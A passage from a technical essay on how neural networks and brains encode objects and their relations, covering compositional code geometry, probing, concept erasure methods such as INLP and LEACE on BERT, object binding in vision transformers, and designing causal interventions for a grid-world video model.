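A perfectly regular code is less flexible because it limits which distinctions a linear readout can make. If the code is just the two blocks' columns, (r, b), no linear readout can tell whether the blocks are in the same column. Bernardi and colleagues measure this flexibility by averaging a linear classifier's accuracy over every split of the conditions into two equal groups. They found a higher average for the neurons than a perfectly regular code with the same generalisation would allow.

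A moderately distorted code can let a linear readout detect a relation between two blocks and still let a readout of one block's position generalize. Suppose the code is (r, b, s), where r and b are the columns of the red and blue blocks (0 for left, 1 for right), and s is 0.5 if the blocks are in the same column and 0 otherwise. A linear readout can detect "same column" from s. Red's shift to the right is (1, 0, −0.5) with blue on the left and (1, 0, 0.5) with blue on the right, so the parallelism score is only 0.6. But a readout of red's column trained with blue on one side is perfect with blue on the other.

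Such structure may appear only with learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes monkeys shown two sets of stimuli, with context signalled by blue or green in one set and by pink or khaki in the other. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other. By the end of learning, a classifier trained to identify the context in one set also worked on the other.

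### Choosing what to hold out

To run this kind of test on a model, the tester fits the readout to codes of single frames. A difference probe trained with blue on the left and tested with blue on the right would still score 100% on the reversing code, because |Δ| is the same in both cases. Training the probe on signed differences, with the direction of movement as part of the label, would reveal the reversal.

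The tester then has to decide how new the test scenes should be. In the hardest version, the blue block is never on the right in the training set, so the readout isn't trained to ignore the block's position. In a milder version, the training set includes every position of every block, but not every combination. Suppose five blocks each have two possible columns, which makes 32 arrangements. Training on six of them, a starting arrangement and the five that each move one block, covers every position and leaves 26 new combinations of familiar positions for testing.

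The result can depend on the choice of training set, so a tester should repeat the test with different sets and report the worst result as well as the average. The variables must also be able to vary independently. On the original grid, two blocks can't share a cell, so some combinations don't exist and the readout can partly predict one block's position from the positions of the others.

Shuffling the labels gives the chance level for a code that has no relation to them, but the relevant alternative is a code that is readable without being regular. Bernardi and colleagues therefore compare the measured generalisation with that of a model that puts each condition at a random place in the code. A classifier trained on every condition can read such a code perfectly, but one trained on only some conditions does no better than guessing, on average, on the rest.

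As with held-out positions, if the encoder saw the tested combinations during its own training, a good result is not evidence that it can handle new ones.

### What perfect and stable transfer requires

Uselis and colleagues ask what a code must look like if readouts trained on part of the data always work on the rest. They call each property a concept. Their main theorem assumes that every concept has two values, that the encoder is fixed, and that gradient descent trains a linear readout with the usual cross-entropy loss. It also assumes three things about the result:

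- Divisibility: the readout has a region of the code for every combination of values.
- Transferability: a readout trained on any allowed training set is right on all combinations.
- Stability: readouts trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for every picture.

An allowed set can be a starting combination plus the combinations made by changing each concept on its own, like the six arrangements of five blocks. It can also be any set of one more than half of the combinations, which would be 17 of the 32.

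Under these assumptions, the code must be a sum with one vector for each concept,

z = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_k,

where u_i depends only on the value of concept i. The shifts for different concepts must also be orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. For the blocks, moving red must always shift the code by the same vector, and that vector must be perpendicular to blue's shift.

The proof uses the known result that when a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent moves the learned boundary towards the one with the widest margin. That boundary crosses the shortest line between the classes at its midpoint. In a set made of a starting arrangement and those one move away from it, only one arrangement has red in its other column. Its code is alone in its class, so it must lie on the edge of the margin. Every arrangement is alone in its class in some allowed set, and stability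 makes the boundary the same for all these sets. Every code therefore lies on an edge of red's margin, and moving the other blocks can't change red's score.

The shortest line between the training sets before and after a red move joins two arrangements that differ only in red's position. Red's shift is therefore the same everywhere and perpendicular to red's boundary. Blue's shift leaves red's score unchanged, so it is parallel to that boundary and perpendicular to red's shift.

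Even if moving an object always shifts the code by the same amount, a readout trained on some arrangements can fail on another. Suppose red's move to the right adds (1, 0) and blue's adds (0.6, 0.8), so the four codes form a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (1.6, 0.8). A readout of red's column is trained on every arrangement except the one with red on the left and blue on the right. The widest-margin boundary is where the first coordinate equals 0.5. The missing arrangement has a first coordinate of 0.6, so the readout wrongly puts red on the right. Of the four ways to leave out one arrangement, two cause a mistake like this. Weights of (0.8, −0.6) would read red's column correctly in all four arrangements, but training on three doesn't always produce them.

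The next table compares this slanted code with the others. A difference probe scores 100% on all four codes. "Transfer" is the accuracy of a readout of red's column that is trained on frames with blue on one side and tested on frames with blue on the other.

| Code | Readout trained on all arrangements | Transfer | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| reversing | 100% | 0% | −0.92 |
| slanted | 100% | 50% | 1 |
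| moderately distorted | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| rotated by 30 degrees | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The slanted code gets full marks for parallelism but transfers no better than guessing, so neither measure can replace the other.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Additive structure is necessary but not sufficient for transfer that is both perfect and stable. The slanted code has additive structure and still fails.

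Additivity and orthogonality together are sufficient in the same two-valued setting. Uselis and colleagues prove that a code with both properties guarantees correct and stable readouts from every allowed training set, provided that each concept shifts the code by a nonzero amount. Without that requirement, a code that never changes would trivially have both properties, even though no concept could be read from it.

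The guarantee is hard to use on a trained model, though, because it requires the structure to hold exactly for every combination. Measuring the structure on familiar combinations doesn't show whether the encoder will place the code for an unfamiliar one where the pattern predicts. The guarantee also doesn't extend to concepts with more than two values under ordinary training.

The theorem also implies that a code that isn't additive can't be ideal, though it may still generalise usefully. The moderately distorted code isn't additive, yet it passed the transfer test. It falls short of the ideal because the learned weights vary somewhat with the arrangements used for training.

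Linear separability guarantees even less about compositional structure. Uselis and colleagues constructed codes for two concepts in which linear readouts classify every combination perfectly, but a sum of one vector per concept explains as little as 32% of the variance. This is possible because each code only has to be on the correct side of the boundaries and can lie anywhere in that region.

If linear probes can read k concepts in every combination, the representation must have at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. For example, three two-valued concepts have eight combinations, but three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions aren't enough.

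### How close vision models come

Uselis and colleagues measured this structure in pretrained vision models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families. They used three collections of pictures that vary in four to seven known properties, such as shape, size, colour and position. They estimated the vector for each value, such as "red", by averaging the codes of all pictures with that value. They then calculated how much of the codes' variance the sums of these vectors explained.

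Before doing so, they kept only the directions that linear probes used and rescaled the code to vary equally in all directions. Without rescaling, one dominant property can inflate the result. In a made-up code with no information about the second of two concepts, the share explained was 99% before rescaling and 56% after.

The sums explained about 40–60% of the variance in the trained models, compared with 12–42% in an untrained one. The average absolute cosine between shifts for different properties was 0.09 to 0.12 in the trained models and 0.32 in the untrained one. The trained models' shifts were therefore close to perpendicular, but less so than random directions in 768 dimensions, which would average about 0.03.

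The models with more additive codes also generalised better. When the researchers trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones, accuracy in all three collections rose with the share of variance explained. This is consistent with the theorem but doesn't show that additivity caused the better results, because stronger models may be better on both measures. The three collections vary the properties of one main object, so they don't test whether a model keeps several objects apart. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concepts can't record which attribute belongs to which object.

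### Orthogonal codes can still overlap

The theorem might seem to contradict the evidence that overlapping codes generalise. Few of the monkeys' neurons responded to only one variable, and Bernardi and colleagues found that generalisation didn't depend mainly on those few. Saanum and colleagues' video model also predicted new trajectories well, even though its codes for different objects shared coordinates.

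The contradiction mostly disappears once we distinguish "orthogonal" from "non-overlapping". Two shifts are orthogonal if the products of their matching coordinates add up to zero. They are non-overlapping if no coordinate changes in both. Non-overlapping shifts are always orthogonal because every product is zero, but orthogonal shifts can overlap completely. In the code rotated by 30 degrees, red's shift is (0.87, 0.5) and blue's is (−0.5, 0.87). Both shifts change both coordinates, but the products are −0.43 and 0.43, which add up to zero. The theorem requires the shifts to be orthogonal but doesn't restrict which coordinates a block uses.

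Saanum and colleagues suggest that overlap helps a model apply what it learns about one object to another, because the same action affects the code similarly for both. But if pushing red sideways and pushing blue sideways shift the code partly in the same direction, the two shifts aren't orthogonal, so linear readouts can't be both correct on every combination and stable across the allowed training sets. If the shared part of the shifts is small, the readouts may still be correct on every combination, but their weights will depend on the training set. The theorem doesn't limit what the video model's own predictor can do with such a code, because that predictor is nonlinear.

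The published similarities compare absolute differences, so they can't show which kind of sharing the video model has. For the code rotated by 30 degrees, red's and blue's absolute differences have a similarity of 0.87, even though the shifts themselves are at right angles. Repeating the comparison with signed differences, for pushes in the same direction, would distinguish the two kinds of sharing.

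## Testing whether the model uses the object information

Every test so far examines only the encoder's output. A video model then computes something from the code, usually a prediction of the next frame's code, and that computation might not use the information a probe reads.

Suppose a code has three coordinates: the red block's column r, the blue block's column b, and 3r. Suppose also that the predictor ignores the third. Moving red by one column changes the code by (1, 0, 3), so a difference probe with an L1 penalty will rely on the third coordinate, where a small weight is enough. The probe scores 100%, but it detects red's movement using the one coordinate that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

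Reversing the probe, so that it predicts the code from known properties, doesn't show whether the model uses the object information either. Shen and colleagues, who recommend the reversal for other reasons, point out that it is still only observation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* doesn't count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. The solution is to change only the object information in the code, which is hard to do, and see whether the output changes.

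### Erasing a property from the code

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to the language model BERT. It tested, for example, whether BERT uses a word's part of speech when it predicts the word. The test has five steps.

1. Train a linear probe to check that the code contains the property at all.
2. Erase the directions that the probe uses, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe beats the majority-class rate by more than one point.
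3. Feed the altered codes to the rest of the model and measure how much worse it predicts words.
4. Erase the same number of random directions instead, and compare the damage.
5. Attach the true labels to the altered codes, retrain the output layer, and check whether the performance comes back.

Step 2 is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Erasing a single direction w of length 1 replaces each code z with z′ = z − (w·z)w. For example, if z = (3, 1) and w = (0.8, 0.6), then w·z = 3 and z′ = (0.6, −0.8). After the erasure, w·z′ = 0 for every code, so a probe with weights w can no longer tell the codes apart.

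Step 4 is needed because any large change to a code can do damage. Step 5 checks whether the erasure removed anything else the model needed.

In the main experiment BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it started from an accuracy of 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (majority rate) | Directions erased, of 768 | Word accuracy after erasing the property | Word accuracy after erasing random directions |
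|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| end of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could easily detect where phrases start and end, but erasing this information did not hurt performance on the task. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance for the task was only 0.085. With only six properties, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the phrase boundaries are better evidence that a model can leave information unused even when probes can detect it.

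Even that result applies only to the layers after the erasure. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. And when they hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, erasing the boundaries lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points.

For the grammatical relations, most of the 87-point drop may have nothing to do with grammar. Erasing 738 of 768 directions leaves very little of the code, and random erasure caused nearly as large a drop.

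### When the probe erases the wrong thing

Amnesic probing assumes that the directions a probe uses are the ones that encode the property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this assumption can fail even when the code is disentangled and the coordinates that encode the property are enough for perfect accuracy. It can fail because training favours the boundary with the widest margin, and a probe can often widen its margin by also using other coordinates.

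In a small example, a code consists of the positions of the red and blue blocks, measured from the middle of their rails, and the probe has to classify the red block as left or right of the middle.

| Code (red, blue) | After one erasure | After two erasures |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |

The first coordinate gives the answer by itself, and a boundary that uses only that coordinate has a margin of 1. But weights of (0.71, 0.71) put all four codes 1.41 from the boundary, so the widest-margin probe depends on blue as much as on red. Erasing the probe's direction changes blue's coordinate in every row. A predictor that used only blue's position would then get worse, and the tester would wrongly conclude that it used red's.

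Step 5 might not expose the mistake. After one erasure, blue's position equals the second coordinate plus 1 if red is on the right, or minus 1 if it is on the left. A retrained output layer given red's side as a label can therefore recover blue's position exactly, so the erasure looks selective. After two erasures, nothing is left to recover, and step 5 would correctly fail.

Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in practice. They trained classifiers in a way that kept them from using a given concept, then erased the concept, which should have made no difference. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words. Its accuracy fell to chance whenever the concept and the task were correlated in the data. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% under the same condition. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly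 concluded that all these classifiers used the concept.

They recommend such a classifier as a standard check on any erasure method. With the blocks, a tester could train a readout of blue's position on frames in which red never moves, then confirm that erasing red doesn't make the readout less accurate. The tester can also prevent much of the problem by placing the blocks independently, so that every position of red occurs with every position of blue. Balancing how often the blocks share a side isn't enough. In the example, they share a side in exactly half the frames, but those are the frames closest to the boundary.

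### Smaller erasures, and edits instead of erasures

Newer methods erase far fewer directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the BERT experiments with two of these methods. Mean projection erases one direction per label, from the average of all other codes to the average code for that label. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. In each cell below, the first number is BERT's word accuracy after erasing the property, and the second is its accuracy after erasing the same number of random directions.

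| Method | Grammatical relation | Part of speech, 45 types | Part of speech, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For two of the three properties, INLP did less damage than random erasure, so it gave no evidence that BERT uses them. The other methods did more damage than random erasure in every case. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but the drop is now 7 to 15 points instead of more than 80, and it still depends on the method. All these figures come from a single run.

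Mean projection also works in the two-block example. The average code is (2, 0) when red is on the right and (−2, 0) when it is on the left, so the method erases only red's coordinate. It would still remove some information about blue's position if blue's average position differed between the two groups. Smaller erasures reduce Kumar and colleagues' problem but don't eliminate it.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a property as used by the model only if a probe can read it, erasing it significantly lowers performance, and erasing a random subspace lowers performance less.

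Another option is to change the property's value instead of erasing it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared both approaches on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. They scored each method on completeness (how fully it changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes another property). They measured both with separate probes, trained on data in which the two properties were independent.

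In BERT's last layer, AlterRep, which switches singular to plural or back, had a completeness of 1.00 and a selectivity of 0.72. INLP, which erases grammatical number, scored 0.33 and 0.78, although both methods used the same classifiers. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure does badly because its result corresponds to no real input. Every subject in an English sentence has a grammatical number, just as every red block shown in a grid-world frame has a position. The low completeness could also be partly an artefact, since the probes that measured it were not trained on erased codes.

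Canby and colleagues conclude that the worst limitations apply to erasure and not to edits. Their results support this for completeness, but on selectivity, which is what Kumar and colleagues were worried about, AlterRep did slightly worse than INLP. Nonlinear edits were also more reliable than linear ones in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers.

### Which patches belong together

Vision transformers are the best-studied case in which researchers have both read and altered information about objects. These networks cut a picture into small square patches and compute a vector for each. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to tell from two patches' vectors, x and y, whether the patches belong to the same object.

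A linear probe is poorly suited to this task because it can only add up a separate score for each patch. For the same reason, it can't tell whether two blocks stand in the same column. A quadratic probe instead computes xᵀWy + b, a weighted sum of products of one coordinate from each patch, plus a constant. If some coordinate is 1 on a mug and −1 on the table under it, multiplying its values in the two patches gives 1 when both are on the mug or both are on the table, and −1 when one is on each.

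The quadratic probe was clearly better from the middle layers on. The test pictures were photographs of everyday scenes. 72.6% of the patch pairs came from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would score 72.6%. The table gives the best layer for each network and a rescaled score, where always answering "different" gets 0 and a perfect probe gets 1.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | Rescaled |
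|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | match different views of a picture | 90.2% | 0.64 |
| ViT-L | name the main object | 84.2% | 0.42 |
| CLIP | match pictures to captions | 82.9% | 0.38 |
| MAE | fill in hidden patches | 76.3% | 0.14 |

Li and colleagues conclude that training matters more than architecture, and the gap between DINOv2 and MAE supports this. Thresholding the distance between two patch vectors scored 77.2%, which accounts for about a quarter of DINOv2's lead over the majority rate.

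They then altered the object information in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large. They used the probe's matrix W to compute a "binding" part of each patch's vector, and shuffled these parts among the patches of the picture. They measured the effect on the loss that DINO's training minimises and on segmentation, which means outlining regions by class (semantic) or object by object (instance).

| Measure | Unaltered | Half shuffled | All shuffled |
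|---|---|---|---|
| semantic segmentation, overlap with true regions | 44.1% | 41.0% | 39.2% |
| instance segmentation, overlap with true regions | 35.1% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| DINO training loss | 0.618 | 0.659 | 0.675 |

Every measure got worse, as expected if the network used the binding part. But Li and colleagues report no control that shuffles an equally large random part of the vectors, so general damage could explain some or all of the effect. They also retrained the segmentation layers on the altered codes, so the segmentation results show how much a new readout can extract, which is close to what a probe measures. The training loss, which rose by 9%, is better evidence because the pretrained network computes it without retraining.

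In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used the true outlines to give every patch its object's average binding part. Instance segmentation improved to 37.0%, while semantic segmentation fell to 43.6%. This improvement is unsurprising because the edit supplies part of the answer. They acknowledge they have not established a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks.

The probe also compares patches differently from the network itself. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) points out that a vision transformer compares patches in its attention layers, which determine how much information each patch takes from every other. Attention has the same mathematical form as the quadratic probe, but the network learns its matrix during its own training, while the probe learns W from object labels. In the two middle-layer examples that Li and colleagues show, the correlations between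 attention weights and the probe's scores were only 0.16 and 0.20.

Other interventions suggest that the result depends heavily on which layers and patches are edited. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (2024) edited the shape and colour of objects inside vision transformers that classify two objects as the same or different. Edits in the first few layers changed the classification as intended, but edits from layer 5 on worked no better than chance. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that probes could decode the order of coloured squares from a model's visual codes. But swapping the codes of the squares' patches didn't reliably change the model's answer, because much of the information was in the background patches. Someone who edited only the squares' patches would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the order.

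### Nearness and class in the same-object signal

An intervention on "object identity" also assumes that the probe detects object identity. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) tested this assumption in DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. A probe that detects identity should link any two patches of an object equally well, but accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. These figures exclude pairs from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "same" would score 100%.

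Large objects contain more distant pairs, so either size or distance could be responsible. To separate the two, Singal grouped the pairs by object size and compared pairs at different distances within each group. The table gives the average probability of "same object" in DINOv3 for pairs that do belong to the same object.

| Distance between the patches | Objects of 8–16 patches | Objects of 16–32 | Objects of 32–64 | Objects of 64 or more |
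|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 patches | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3–6 patches | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 6–10 patches | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 10–15 patches | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 15–22 patches | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The numbers fall down every column but change much less along the rows, so distance matters much more than size. Singal describes the decline with the curve

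P(d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

in which one part fades with distance d and the other, c, stays constant. On a second collection of photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43. The decline also appeared with two other types of probe and in CLIP. A constant of 0.43 doesn't by itself show a lasting link between distant patches. For that, it has to be higher than the probability the probe gives to equally distant patches from different objects.

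Singal argues that the constant part tracks class. The probe wrongly joined patches from two objects of the same class, such as two chairs, 12 to 13 points more often than patches from objects of different classes. Objects of the same class might be closer together or differ in size, so Singal compared pairs within groups of similar distance, then within groups of similar size, and averaged over the groups. The gap was still 12.6 points when matched for distance and 13.1 when matched for size. A simple similarity threshold produced a gap of only 5 to 6 points, so the probe picks up more about class than raw similarity does. The probe also seemed to do 8 to 10 points better on partly hidden objects than on fully visible ones, but this advantage disappeared among objects of similar size.

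*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gives the general criterion that a probe's score shouldn't depend on another property when the target property is held fixed. The same-object probe fails this criterion because its score for two patches of the same object depends on how far apart they are. But the probe detects more than nearness and similarity. *I Walk the Line* (2026) trained probes on scenes whose objects had identical shapes, colours and textures. The probes regularly did better on whole objects than on versions with scrambled patches, so they also respond to an object's unbroken outline.

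The signal is therefore best described as a mixture of nearness, continuity and class that usually agrees with object identity. This also weakens the evidence from the shuffling experiment. Segmentation depends on a patch's class and on which patches are near it, so shuffling a part that contains this information would hurt performance even if the network did not represent individual objects. Singal ran no intervention, and suggests disturbing the network's position information as the next step.

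### Retraining can change the answer

Some researchers test what a model knows by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a new task, and then measuring how well it does. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning changes what the test is meant to measure. They compared fine-tuning with probes on frozen codes in models trained to predict the next state of a physical system. The table gives average percentage errors on unfamiliar conditions for two of these systems. The tasks were to recover the gravitational force on an orbiting body and the internal energy of an exploding star.

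| Method | Orbits | Supernova |
|---|---|---|
| linear probe, frozen model | 24.5% | 140.4% |
| small neural network as probe, frozen model | 22.5% | 125.5% |
| last layer retrained | 45.3% | 65.0% |
| whole model retrained | 81.5% | 18.3% |

Results after fine-tuning understated what the orbit model had learned and overstated what the supernova models had learned. In the orbit model, a linear probe's predictions of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the truth, but after fine-tuning the correlation was 0.05, because fine-tuning damaged information the model already had. The supernova models had never learned to predict their system well, and probes on their frozen codes found little information. Their low error after fine-tuning reflects what the models learned during fine-tuning.

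The orbit result reflects the fine-tuning data as much as the method. Every example had the same star mass, and Internò and colleagues found that the retrained model still encoded mass but had partly lost its encodings of speed and distance. More varied examples might have done less harm.

They extend the warning to nonlinear probes, but their evidence is much weaker. A probe on a frozen model can't alter the codes, and in both experiments the small neural network gave nearly the same result as the linear probe. The well-known risk with a powerful probe is that it solves the task itself. In an intervention, it is safest to also freeze everything after the edit, since a retrained layer can learn to compensate for the damage.

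### Designing an intervention for a difference probe

A difference probe doesn't provide a direction to erase, because its weights apply to |Δ|, which gives the size of each coordinate's change but not its sign. Using the weights as a direction in the code can remove information about the wrong object. In the code rotated by 30 degrees, a step of the red block gives |Δ| = (0.87, 0.5) and a step of the blue block gives (0.5, 0.87). A probe can identify red by checking whether the first entry is larger, using weights (1, −1). But blue's signed shift is (−0.5, 0.87), which lies almost along the same line as those weights. Erasing that direction would remove 93% of the variance due to blue and only 7% of the variance due to red.

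The tester has to go back to the signed differences. *Learning Robust Intervention Representations with Delta Embeddings* (2025) represents a change as a signed difference, the code after the change minus the code before it. Averaging the signed differences over many pairs in which red moves one cell up gives a vector v, and adding v to a new code should have the same effect as moving red up one cell. The average can also include downward moves if their differences are negated first. Sideways moves need a separate vector.

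Adding v is safer than erasing its direction. In the slanted code from the previous section, red's shift is (1, 0) and blue's is (0.6, 0.8). Erasing red's direction shrinks blue's shift to (0, 0.8), while adding (1, 0) moves red without moving blue.

The pairs used to compute v must come from scenes other than the one being edited. Adding a scene's own difference to its code gives the code of the real frame in which red has moved, so it doesn't test v.

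It's also not enough to check that red appears one cell higher in the prediction, because a predictor could pass that check by copying its input. The grid world allows a better test because blocks obstruct each other.

1. Choose a frame in which the cell to the right of the blue block is empty and the red block is directly below that cell.
2. Encode the frame and add v, which should move red into the empty cell.
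3. Give the predictor the edited code and the action "push blue right".
4. Read blue's column from the predicted code with an ordinary linear probe, trained beforehand on real frames.

Without the edit, blue should move. If it doesn't move after the edit, the model must have used red's new position to work out what happens to blue. The test needs three controls: a random vector of the same length as v, the upward vector of another block far from blue, and a check that the edit itself doesn't change blue's column as read from the code. Blue should still move in the first two controls.

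If blue moves despite the edit, the model may not use red's position, or may use it in a form that v doesn't capture. A model that has never learned about obstruction would give the same result, so the tester should first put red in blue's way in a real frame and confirm that the model predicts a blocked push. The signed differences should also be consistent across scenes. In the reversing code described earlier, red's shift is (1, 0, 0.2) or (−1, 0, 0.2) depending on blue, so the average is (0, 0, 0.2). Adding that to (0, 0, 0) gives a code that matches no real frame, and the test would fail even if the predictor depended entirely on red's position.

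In their published tests, Saanum and colleagues read the contrastive world model's code but never altered it. The slot decoder that redrew the individual cubes was a new network trained on the frozen code, so it can't show what the model's own predictor does. Their model and the grid world would suit the blocked-push test well, because the difference probe already scores close to 100% there and the frames are easy to generate.
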